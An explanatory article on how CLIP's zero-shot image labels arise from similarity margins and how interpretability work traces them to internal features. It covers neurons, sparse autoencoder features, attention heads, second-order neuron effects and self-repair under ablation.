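# How CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Labels Depend on a Few Internal Features, and How Those Features Can Be Steered

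## How CLIP chooses a label, and what counts as an internal feature

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. One network turns an image into a list of numbers. The other turns text into a list of the same length, and training makes the two lists similar when the text fits the image. To classify an image, someone writes down candidate class names, the text network converts each one into a list, and the class whose list is closest to the image's list becomes the label. People call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of those classes.

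Developers have since put CLIP's image network inside larger vision-language systems, so its mistakes can affect those systems too. Researchers have found parts of the network that respond to things a person can name, such as snow or a written word. If a wrong label depends on only a handful of these parts, an engineer could trace the cause and switch it off without changing the rest, but this would be nearly impossible if the label depends on thousands of parts together. This section starts with the arithmetic that produces a label, because it determines how large an effect any one part must have to change the label.

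### From an image and some names to a label

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, describes an image encoder and a text encoder that OpenAI trained together on 400 million images from the web, each with its accompanying text. The training is contrastive, which means that it works by comparison. Take a batch of N image–text pairs and compute the similarity of every image to every text. Of the N × N results, N belong to true pairs and the rest to mismatches. Training pushes the true pairs up and the mismatches down. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image's half of the loss for pair i as

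−log [ exp(x_i·t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(x_i·t_j / τ) ]

where x_i is the image embedding, t_j is the text embedding of the j-th caption, and τ is a number called the temperature. This is a multiple-choice question: given the image, which of the N captions came with it? The other half of the loss asks the reverse question for each caption, and training minimises the average of the two.

CLIP divides each embedding by its own length, so both have length one. Their dot product x·t is therefore their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. The squared distance between them is 2(1 − x·t), so the text most similar to the image is also the closest to it.

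To classify, the user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a {class}". The template helps because the training captions were mostly phrases, and because a bare word like "crane" could mean a bird or a machine. Many users write several templates and average the resulting text embeddings, which still leaves one vector per class. Ren, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, found that this averaging took one version of CLIP from 83.5% to 85.3% on a set of ImageNet classes (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs), and did almost nothing for the same version on another collection. The label is the class c with the largest x·t_c, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

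p(a) = exp(s · x·t_a) / Σ_c exp(s · x·t_c)

The scale s is 1/τ. CLIP learned it during training, with a cap of 100, and it ended at the cap, so the code page of OpenAI's *CLIP* describes the model's outputs as cosine similarities times 100. The scale affects how uneven the probabilities are but not which class ranks first. At 100 they are very uneven, because each extra 0.01 of similarity multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

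CLIP chooses a label in much the same way as a conventional image classifier, whose final linear layer takes the dot product of the image's representation with one weight vector per class and passes the results through a softmax. CLIP uses text embeddings as the weight vectors and has no constant term. A conventional network learns its weights from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder computes them from whatever class names it is given. Once the names are fixed, the weights are the same for every image, so any difference in how CLIP labels two images comes from the image encoder. Studies of CLIP's labels therefore concentrate on that encoder.

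### The margin

Only differences between similarities matter to the label, so it helps to have a name for them. The margin between class a and class b is

margin = x·t_a − x·t_b = x·(t_a − t_b)

When a is the winning class and b a rival, the margin is positive, and the label flips if something drives it below zero.

A small example with made-up vectors shows how this works. Let embeddings have three coordinates, and let

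t_cat = (0.8, 0.6, 0), t_dog = (0.6, 0.8, 0), x = (0.7, 0.5, 0.51).

All three vectors have length one, up to rounding in x. The image's similarity is 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86 to "cat" and 0.42 + 0.40 = 0.82 to "dog", a margin of 0.04. Without any scale, the softmax would give "cat" a probability of 51%. With a scale of 100, the odds become e⁴ to 1, about 55 to 1, and the probability rises to 98%. A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a near-certain label, and any change that reduces the margin by more than 0.04 switches this label to "dog".

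The difference vector t_cat − t_dog is (0.2, −0.2, 0), so the first coordinate of x adds 0.14 to the margin, the second subtracts 0.10, and the third adds nothing, even though its value of 0.51 is slightly larger than the second's. A coordinate can therefore be large in the image embedding without affecting the choice between "cat" and "dog". The margin can never exceed the distance between the two text embeddings, which here is about 0.28, so the closer two class texts lie to each other, the less any image can separate them.

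Real similarities are much lower than 0.86. *Modest-Align* (2025), a paper on training models like CLIP, reports that between 91.9% and 99.1% of matching image-caption pairs in four widely used datasets scored below 0.35. Liang and colleagues' findings help explain why. CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, with centres 0.82 apart, so no image is very close to any text. This separation does less harm to classification than one might expect, because whatever all the class texts have in common cancels out of t_a − t_b.

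Margins on real images are similar to the one in the example, or smaller. In a demonstration on OpenAI's code page, CLIP compares a diagram with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and returns probabilities of 0.993, 0.004 and 0.003. Inverting the softmax shows that "a diagram" leads "a dog" by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity. In another demonstration on the same page, CLIP chooses among 100 classes and gives "snake" 65% and "turtle" 12%, which corresponds to a lead of less than 0.02 in cosine similarity.

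Ren and colleagues measured CLIP's image-text similarities on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Averaged over 15 of the classes, the similarity between an image and a class text was 0.20, and for the correct text it was only 0.26. The median margin between the correct class and its strongest rival was 0.005, which at a scale of 100 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, and clear photographs should have larger margins, so 0.005 is probably near the low end. Even so, about half of the CIFAR-100 images were either already mislabeled or would be if the margin fell by 0.005.

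The same group then changed CLIP's labels by changing only the list of candidate names. CLIP labelled 81.2% of the insect photographs correctly when the list had five insect names, but 57.0% when the other 95 class names were added. Adding three words chosen to lower accuracy ("bitmap", "automobile insurance" and "equidae") cut it by 52.7 percentage points on a ten-class dataset. A label therefore depends on both the image and the list, and any claim that the label depends on some feature is also a claim about both.

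### Inside the image encoder

OpenAI released CLIP with two kinds of image encoder, and most work on internal features concerns the vision transformer. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the parts of this encoder in a way that relates them directly to the margin.

The encoder first cuts the image into square patches. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions, uses 49 patches, each 32 pixels on a side. It converts each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, called a token, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image. The model later reads the result from this token.

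The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in ViT-B/32. No layer replaces a token. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer makes two updates in turn:

ẑ = z + attention(z), then z′ = ẑ + MLP(ẑ)

Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each gives every token a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on the image and sum to one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix to get a few thousand numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by another matrix to get back to 768 numbers. The few thousand units in the middle are called neurons. Each neuron has its own vector, which is the same for every image. For each token,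 the neuron has an activation that depends on the image, and it adds the vector times that activation to the residual stream.

After the last layer, the encoder multiplies only the class token by a projection matrix P, which maps the token's 768 numbers to 512 numbers in the shared space. Scaling the result to length one gives the image embedding x.

Because each layer only adds to the class token, the image embedding before that scaling is the sum of P times the initial class token, P times each attention update to it, and P times each MLP update to it. Taking the dot product with t_a − t_b expresses the margin as a sum too, so each layer, and each head within a layer, adds or subtracts a definite amount, as the coordinates did in the toy example with 0.14 and −0.10.

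Gandelsman and colleagues leave layer normalisation, which rescales the tokens at several points in the encoder, out of their main derivation and deal with it in an appendix. A more serious limit is that the sum captures only what a part writes directly into the class token. An early layer also changes the input of every later layer, but that influence is included in the later layers' terms. A neuron that fires on a patch token contributes nothing directly, because the encoder discards the patch tokens at the end. It can affect the label only if a later attention head carries its output to the class token.

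### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are easy to find and switch off, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it harder to use them to explain what a label depends on. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes CLIP neurons that represent both ships and cars. Switching off such a neuron to stop the model from relying on ships would also damage its handling of cars.

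A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions at most 768 directions can stand at right angles to one another. If the network keeps track of several thousand properties, their directions must overlap, and any single coordinate or neuron will pick up a bit of many of them. The network can get away with this as long as few of the properties turn up in the same image. On this account the better unit is a direction: a vector in a layer's activation space, along which some property of the image may vary. Every neuron has a direction, namely the fixed vector that it writes, but a useful direction need not belong to any neuron. (Some studies also use "neuron" for a single coordinate of the residual stream, which is something else again.)

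The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is the most common tool for finding such directions. It is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of one layer while CLIP itself stays frozen. For an activation vector z it produces the decomposition

z = f_1(z) n_1 + f_2(z) n_2 + … + f_m(z) n_m + b + ε(z)

Each n_j is a direction of length one, and together these directions form the dictionary. Each f_j(z) is a non-negative number that gives the strength of direction j in the activation z. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(z) is the reconstruction error, the part of z that the SAE fails to rebuild. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction n_j and its activation f_j(z). *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*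 (Lim, Choi et al., 2024) both use dictionaries of 49,152 entries for a 768-dimensional residual stream, or 64 entries per dimension.

With so many directions available, there are endless ways to write the same z. What singles one out is the demand that most of the f_j be zero. The usual way to impose it is a sparsity penalty, as in the loss that Lim and colleagues minimised:

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j(z)

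Here ẑ is the reconstruction, everything in the decomposition except ε(z). The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Because the L1 penalty depends on the size of each activation, it also shrinks the features that stay active. The alternative is a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the others to zero, and drops the penalty. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs of both kinds, with k at 64, 128 or 256.

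The loss trains the SAE to reconstruct the activation, not to preserve CLIP's labels or to find features that mean something to a person. Both omissions matter, but the first matters more because margins are so small. Researchers usually report reconstruction error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the average of ‖ε(z)‖² divided by the variance of z. A direction that varies little from image to image adds little to FVU, so the SAE can miss it with little penalty, even though it may decide between two similar classes. When Lim and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, keeping every feature, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.25% to 64.82%. Adding ε(z) back in avoids this drop, but the label then depends partly on a remainder that no one has examined.

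### What "a few features" can mean

"The label depends on a few features" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

"A few internal features" may mean that few features are active on the image, which can be checked by counting them. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active SAE features on a typical patch token, around 1% of the dictionary and 3 to 14 times as many as in comparable SAEs for the language model GPT-2. The count for a whole image will be higher, since different patches activate different features. For neurons, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) found that each neuron's effect through later attention heads is significant for fewer than 2% of images. So on an average image, fewer than 2% of a layer's neurons matter in that way, perhaps 60 out of 3,072. SAE counts, however, depend partly on how the SAE is trained. If k is 64,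 at most 64 features per token will be active whatever CLIP is doing, and a heavier sparsity penalty would have lowered the count of 300 too. Knowing that a feature is active also isn't enough to tell how much it affects the label, as the third coordinate in the cat example shows.

Saying that a label depends on a few features may mean that few features are needed, so that removing them changes the label. In the cat example, setting the first coordinate to zero leaves a margin of −0.10 and the label becomes "dog". Setting the second to zero raises the margin to 0.14, and setting the third to zero changes nothing, so one coordinate out of three is needed. (Rescaling x to length one afterwards multiplies both similarities by the same positive number, so it cannot change the label.) The result depends on what "remove" means. Suppose the first coordinate averages 0.65 over many images, and the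 researcher resets it to this average instead of zero. The margin becomes 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.03, the label stays "cat", and the coordinate no longer counts as needed. Redundancy can also hide a dependence. If two features each add 0.10 to the margin and the rest of the network subtracts 0.06, removing either one leaves 0.04 and the label stays the same, while removing both changes it. The 2024 neuron study reports that CLIP is redundant in this way, with many neurons encoding the same concept.

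Depending on a few features may also mean that those features are enough to preserve the label when all the others are removed. Keeping only the first coordinate gives 0.56 for "cat" and 0.42 for "dog", so that coordinate is enough to preserve the label "cat". If we add a third class, "fox", with text embedding (1, 0, 0), the full image scores 0.70 against it, well below its scores for "cat" and "dog", and the label does not change. With only the first coordinate, however, "fox" still scores 0.70 and beats "cat" at 0.56. The coordinate is still needed, but it is no longer enough. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a small set of features is enough only if it keeps the label's score above those of the other 999.

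Lim and colleagues tested each of the last two claims separately. For every class, they listed the SAE features most often active on training images of that class. One mask switches off the top k features and keeps the rest, to test whether those k are needed. Another keeps only the top k, to test whether they are enough. Because the lists are made per class, the tests show which features usually lead to the label "cat" across many photographs, and a particular photograph may get its label from other features.

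## What individual features respond to

Knowing roughly what a feature responds to makes it easier to test whether a label depends on it. Researchers usually find this out by running a large collection of images through CLIP and looking at the ones that activate the feature most strongly.

### One subject in several forms

In 2005, neuroscientists reported neurons in the human brain that each responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or her written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) described similar neurons in CLIP. The best-known example fires for photographs and comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, for photographs of spiders, and for an image of the word "spider". The paper compared it with a person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier, which fires for photographs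 of faces but hardly at all for drawings of faces or for text.

The CLIP model, RN50x4, has a convolutional image encoder instead of a vision transformer, and the neurons are units in its last convolutional layer. The researchers judged a sample of 50 neurons by looking at the real images that activated each one most, synthetic images optimised to activate it as much as possible, and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They could interpret 76% of the neurons (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had parts a person could name, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 6%.

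Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can give the wrong idea of what it responds to. Researchers hand-labelled about 650 images for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, covering a range of activation levels. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% of the images were related to Trump. The neuron also fires, more weakly, for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. A neuron for East Africa was less consistent. Its strongest activations came from flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to follow the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Naming this neuron from its top images alone would miss what usually activates it.

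Goh and colleagues also found early signs that a few neurons can hold much of the information needed to identify an image's class. Their linear classifier used only about three neurons per ImageNet class, yet its top five guesses included the correct class for 56.4% of images. That is poor by modern standards but far better than chance with a thousand classes. Because the classifier learned its weights from labelled images, the result shows that those neurons carry information about the class, but not whether CLIP's text embeddings rely on the same neurons.

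CLIP recognises some things for which researchers could find no dedicated neuron. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the same work, gives the example of San Francisco. CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from the city, and sometimes from which neighbourhood, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of "California" and "city". They suspected that a direction, or some more complicated structure, held the information.

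### Scoring how alike the images are

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions, but they produce tens of thousands of features, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, therefore proposed a monosemanticity score, which measures how much the images that activate a feature resemble one another. For feature k it is

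MS_k = Σ a_n a_m s_nm / Σ a_n a_m

where both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The number a_n is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled so that the lowest activation in the collection becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The number s_nm is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate image model, DINOv2. The score is thus an average similarity, in which a pair counts for more if both images activate the feature strongly.

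Suppose a collection has two photographs of koalas and one of a ruler. The koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.05 to the ruler photograph. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.9 on the koalas and 0.1 on the ruler scores about 0.75. Swapping the activations on the second koala and the ruler lowers the score to about 0.13.

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on class tokens from five points in a large CLIP vision transformer and compared the SAE features with the token's raw coordinates, which they call "neurons". The best raw coordinate scored 0.01 at all five points. The best SAE feature scored at least 0.57, even when the SAE had only as many features as the token had coordinates, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

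Part of this gap probably comes from the rescaling. A raw coordinate takes both positive and negative values, so an average image falls somewhere in the middle of the 0-to-1 range and still gets a good deal of weight. The score then averages over nearly all pairs of images and comes out close to the similarity of two random images, whatever the top images look like. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most images, so they add nothing to the sum, and the score partly measures how rarely the feature fires.

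People broadly agree with the score. Seventy-one online workers compared pairs of image sets in 1,000 questions, with three answers per question. The majority chose the higher-scoring set as the more focused one 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6%, barely better than guessing, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 or more. The score can therefore distinguish a clear feature from a muddled one, but small differences in it are not a reliable guide to which feature is clearer.

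The SAE's features were more focused when fewer were active per image, but they explained less of the variance in the activations. The SAE explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature per image and 74.9% with 50. The main experiments used 20, which left about a third of the variance unexplained.

Monosemanticity scores also depend on which model measures the similarity between images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) scored SAEs using three different models. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.07 with DINOv3, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.52 with CLIP, because some models place all their embeddings in one part of the space. The monosemanticity scores followed the same order, so CLIP's features look more monosemantic when CLIP itself measures similarity. Scores from studies that use different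 similarity models are therefore not comparable.

Their alternative needs no outside model. For every two images that activate a feature, it divides the number of SAE features active on both images by the number active on at least one. The feature's score is the average over all pairs. On SAEs for DINOv3, this score correlated with the monosemanticity score above 0.75 in 16 of 18 cases, while on SAEs for CLIP the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. The method assumes that images with one thing in common have other things in common too, as pictures of wings tend to include beaks and feathers. That assumption suits a feature for birds, but a feature for the colour red, active on both roses and fire engines, would score badly even though it responds to a single property.

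### Naming thousands of features

A high score means that a feature's images are alike, but it doesn't give the feature a name. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) automated the naming in *From What to How*. They trained a top-k SAE with 30,000 features and k = 64 on ImageNet images, and applied it to the class token after the last transformer layer. This layer is convenient because only layer normalisation and the projection P come between it and the image embedding.

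A feature's label comes from the images that activate it most. Their embeddings from a different CLIP-like model, MobileCLIP-S2, are averaged, and the average is compared with the text embeddings of ImageNet-21k's class names, a much longer list than the usual thousand. The label is the class name with the highest similarity after subtracting the average's similarity to an empty text.

The SAE features received 5,363 distinct labels, while principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, received fewer than 500. This is good evidence that the SAE represents a wider range of concepts, but the comparison is uneven because the SAE has many more features to label. The number of principal components can't exceed the number of coordinates in the token, which is about a thousand in the ViT-L/14 model. The SAE for that model had 17,455 features that fired on at least 20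 images. If the 5,363 labels belong to those features, each label applied to about three features on average, and the principal components may have had no more repetition than that.

The procedure also gives every feature a name, whether or not its images have anything in common. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by measuring how visually similar each feature's top images are, which they call clarity, and most features scored low. Clarity had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly a feature activates on its top 20 images, so the features that activate most strongly are usually the ones a person can make sense of. This makes it more plausible to explain a label by its few strongest features, but explaining the whole label is harder because the many weak features add up and most of them are hard to interpret.

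A feature can get the wrong name even when what it responds to is clear. Some features responded to clip art, video-game renderings or maps of US states. None of these is on the list of class names, so the procedure had to give those features the closest name on the list. MobileCLIP-S2 may also share some of CLIP's confusions, such as between the two meanings of "crane", and a mistake made by both models would look like agreement.

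*Sparse CLIP* (2026) built sparse features into CLIP's training, so that words and images activate the same features. It then named each feature by the words that activated it most, from a vocabulary of 98,619, without using any other model. The top images for the "dog" and "cat" features included realistic photographs, abstract logos and pictures of written text, much like the Spider-Man neuron. This naming method needs features that text can activate directly, which an SAE trained only on image activations lacks.

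Knowing a feature's correct name is not enough to know what in the image it responds to. A "dog" feature might respond to the whole animal or just to fur, and the same photographs would activate it most strongly in either case. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tried to separate these cases in *Beyond Semantics* by cropping each image twice, with the second crop shifted by a single patch, and measuring how far the feature's activation moved across the patches that both crops contained. If a feature detects local detail, its activation should stay on the same fur, whereas the activation of a feature that depends on the whole scene may move elsewhere. In the ViT-B/16 model, 17,329 of 24,576 features stayed roughly in place and 7,247 moved. Those that moved were mostly active on a few patch tokens of unusually large magnitude, which earlier work had linked to information about the image as a whole.

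### Predicting when the label is wrong

If features track what CLIP has recognised in an image, their activations should help predict whether its label is right. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested this in *FailSAE*. They passed each token from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder through an SAE with 49,152 features, then averaged each feature's activation over all the tokens. They kept the 300 largest averages and set the rest to zero. A small neural network used these values to sort the image into one of four groups: correctly labelled, mislabelled although the photograph was normal, mislabelled after a corruption such as blur, or mislabelled after a deliberate attack.

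Ma and colleagues first trained the SAE in the ordinary way, to reconstruct activations. They then froze it and trained the small network on images whose outcome they knew. Finally, they trained both together, so that the SAE's features could shift towards whatever helped predict failure. CLIP stayed the same throughout.

On ImageNet, the system chose the right group out of four for 73.0% of images and distinguished right labels from wrong ones with 80.5% accuracy. The table gives the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. SuperMentor, the strongest competitor, is a network that predicts errors from the image itself.

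| Test images | Raw tokens, no SAE | Ordinary SAE | SAE retrained on failures | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.6% | 82.1% | 93.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.2% | 73.4% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| ImageNet | 64.6% | 70.2% | 81.4% | 77.6% |

The ordinary SAE helps a little, and most of the gain comes from retraining it on known failures. Accuracy rose as more features were kept, from 50 up to 300, but on ImageNet it was 73.0% with 300 features and 72.1% with all 49,152. So 300 features, which is more than a few, were enough for this task.

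Ma and colleagues also compared the features active when CLIP labelled images correctly with those active when it mislabelled them. They called a feature class-specific if its top ten images came from few classes. Among the 1,000 features most often active on correctly labelled images, 703 were class-specific. On mislabelled images, the count fell to 586 for normal photographs, 616 for corrupted ones and 627 for attacked ones, and more of the 1,000 were features shared by many classes or tied to image style.

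CLIP may mislabel an image because its class-specific features fail to fire, but both could also have a common cause. An unclear photograph, for example, would activate fewer of those features and be harder to label. Similarly, if most attacks on images succeed, a network can predict many errors just by detecting traces of an attack. The predictor is also a separate network with its own weights, so the 300 features it relies on need not be the ones that CLIP's label relies on.

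### Responding to cats without affecting the label "cat"

All of this evidence has the same gap, because a feature may fire on every cat and still not help the label "cat" win, like the third coordinate in the earlier cat example. Suppose a feature that responds to fur has an activation of 5 on a photograph of a cat. If each unit of activation adds 0.01 to the image's similarity with both "cat" and "dog", the feature raises both similarities by 0.05 and doesn't change the margin between them, though it would still help "cat" against "truck". A weaker feature with an activation of 1, which adds 0.02 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog", increases the margin by 0.01. That is twice the median margin that Ren and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100, yet the fur feature would rank higher by activation.

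When Dreyer and colleagues switched off the most active features in two of the larger CLIP models, the results suggested that some of these features contribute nothing to the similarity with the correct class text and may even reduce it. Pach and colleagues forced SAE features on inside LLaVA, a system that feeds CLIP's image tokens to a language model, and found that some features that detected a concept had no clear effect on the generated text. The features that Ro and colleagues studied come from final-layer patch tokens, which CLIP discards, so a "dog" feature there cannot affect the zero-shot label.

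## Calculating what each neuron contributes to the label

To find which features help a label win, researchers need to know how much each part of the image encoder adds to the margin. They can calculate much of this without removing any parts, because the image embedding is a sum. The calculation is simple for attention heads and takes one more step for neurons.

### Attention heads

Each attention layer's update to the class token is itself a sum over heads and tokens. A head multiplies token z_i by the attention weight a_i that it gives that token, and then by a fixed matrix W, its output matrix. After the projection P, the contribution of one token through one head is

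a_i · P W z_i

This vector lies in the shared space, so its dot product with t_cat − t_dog is how much the head adds to the margin from that image patch, before CLIP scales the embedding to length one.

In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used this sum to find out which layers contribute directly to the embedding. They replaced each MLP's direct contribution with its average over ImageNet images, which removed anything specific to one image from that contribution. Accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 points, for example from 75.25% to 74.12% in ViT-L/14. Averaging out the early attention layers also did little harm. Almost everything that distinguishes one image's embedding from another's came directly from the last four attention layers, which have 64 heads in total in ViT-L/14.

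To describe each head's output, they used a pool of 3,498 sentences about images, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each head, their algorithm picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across images, subtracts that direction, and repeats. When they kept only the part of each head's output that lay along the directions of 60 such sentences and averaged out the rest, ViT-L/14 still reached 72.77% accuracy. Some heads had an obvious speciality, such as shapes, colours, letters or the number of objects. The top sentences for one shape head were about a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. Many heads had no clear role.

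*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reaches similar conclusions without using any images. It splits each head's matrix into its main output directions and matches each direction to a few phrases. The first direction of one head in ViT-L/14 matched "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". But with only 64 heads to cover everything that CLIP recognises, each has to handle many things, so researchers also want to understand the thousands of neurons in each layer.

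### From a neuron to the label

Neurons belong to the MLPs, whose direct contributions barely change from image to image, so they influence the label mainly through later attention heads. In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues calculated how much of a neuron's output reaches the embedding by this route, and named the result the neuron's second-order effect. For neuron n it is

φ_n = Σ_h Σ_i p_i · a_{i,h} · P W_h w_n

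where h runs over all the heads in later layers and i over all the tokens. The calculation follows the neuron's output in order:

1. On token i, the neuron has activation p_i and adds p_i times its fixed vector w_n to the token.
2. A later head h gives that token the weight a_{i,h} when it updates the class token.
3. The head's output matrix W_h transforms the neuron's vector.
4. The projection P takes the result into the shared space.

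The activations and attention weights depend on the image, while P W_h w_n is the same for every image. (Layer normalisation adds some further terms, which the experiments include.)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the patch showing a cat's ear and zero elsewhere. One later head gives that patch a weight of 0.2, and the dot product of P W_h w_n with t_cat − t_dog is 0.02 for that head, so the neuron adds 3 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.012 through it. A second head gives the patch a weight of 0.1 and has a dot product of −0.01, which subtracts 0.003. The total is 0.009. If the embedding has length 1.5 before scaling, the neuron adds 0.006 to the margin, slightly more than the median margin that Ren and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100.

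### Results for ViT-B/32

To see which layers' neurons matter most, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's second-order effect with its average over about 5,000 ImageNet images, one layer at a time. The accuracy of ViT-B/32 fell most for layers 8, 9 and 10, counting from 0 to 11. These layers come just before or among the attention layers that produce most of the embedding. In the larger ViT-L/14, the biggest drop was smaller and the effects were spread over more layers, so the concentration in a few layers is partly specific to the smaller model.

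Each neuron's effects were also concentrated in a few images. When the researchers kept each neuron's true effect only on images where it was large and used its average effect on the rest, accuracy hardly changed. When they instead used the average on just the 100 images where each neuron's effect was largest, accuracy dropped sharply. They concluded that each neuron matters for fewer than 2% of images. For an average image, that means at most about 180 of the more than 9,000 neurons in layers 8 to 10 matter, which is still a lot to examine by hand.

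A neuron could in principle write in a different direction through each later head. In practice, one direction per neuron was nearly enough. The researchers approximated each second-order effect as

φ_n(I) ≈ x_n(I) · r_n + b_n

where r_n is a fixed direction, b_n is the neuron's average effect, and only the number x_n(I) depends on the image. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation cost almost no accuracy. It makes the neurons much easier to study, because r_n · (t_cat − t_dog) is a single fixed number that gives the direction and strength of the neuron's push between the two labels. Someone can therefore rank a layer's neurons for any pair of class names before looking at an image, and the same group used such rankings to generate images that mislead CLIP.

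The approximation is less exact than the accuracy figure suggests. In layer 9, the main direction explained 48.2% of the variance in the second-order effects, so about half of the variance lies in other directions. The errors may cancel when the effects of thousands of neurons are added together, or they may not affect the choice between ImageNet classes. Individual labels can also change while accuracy stays the same, since some images can go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right.

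In CLIP's convolutional encoders, by contrast, one direction does not fully capture a neuron's contribution. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, found that representing each neuron with one direction lowered the accuracy of the RN50x16 model from 70.7% to 66.9%, and even four directions gave only 70.0%. Giving each pair of a neuron and a later attention head its own direction restored accuracy to 70.7%. Some pairs were more specific than the neuron itself. For example, one neuron responded to butterflies, and its pairing with one of the heads responded to clothing with butterflies on it. Keeping a fixed 20% of the pairs, which is still more than 20,000, was enough to hold accuracy within about 5% of the original.

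### Why switching neurons off shows less

Instead of calculating the neurons' contributions, researchers can switch the neurons off and measure how accuracy changes. Gandelsman and colleagues tried both approaches on layer 9 of ViT-B/32, a model that labels about 63% of ImageNet images correctly when intact. Replacing the second-order effects of all the layer's neurons with their averages reduced accuracy to 29.6%. Setting the neurons' activations to their averages and letting the rest of the network run as usual reduced it to 52.3%.

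The difference comes from later layers. The second-order calculation subtracts the neurons' contributions from the final sum and leaves everything else unchanged. In an ordinary ablation, later layers receive a changed input, and here their changed outputs made up for part of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair.

Most of what is known about self-repair comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with that layer's output on other prompts, and a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. This happened even though the developers had trained the model without dropout, which switches off random units during training and might have taught the model to compensate for missing units.

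Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured the size of this self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, then later parts have made up the other 0.3. They found that self-repair was usually partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from layer normalisation, which divides the token by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the token, so the token is divided by a smaller number and what remains becomes larger. In CLIP, this should matter little at the end, where the model scales the embedding to length one anyway, but it could still matter in the normalisation before each later layer.

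Self-repair may come from components that already oppose a neuron in the intact model, rather than from a backup that switches on when the neuron is removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually reduced the signal of important neurons in four language models instead of deleting it. For 68 of the 81 later components that these neurons could reach, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. A backup's contribution would have stayed flat and then jumped. If the opposing components are already active, removing a neuron also removes the opposition it causes.

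If CLIP works the same way, the second-order effect overstates how much the label depends on a neuron. Suppose a neuron adds 0.05 to the margin through later heads, and a later neuron that reads its output subtracts 0.03. The second-order effect is 0.05, but removing the neuron lowers the margin by only 0.02. The second-order effect is useful for finding out what the neuron does, but an engineer who switches the neuron off to fix a wrong label should expect the smaller change. The evidence for fixed opposition comes only from language models, though something similar to self-repair also occurs in vision models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that compensation in MambaVision, a hybrid vision model, depended on what the removed block had computed and not on the size of the disturbance.

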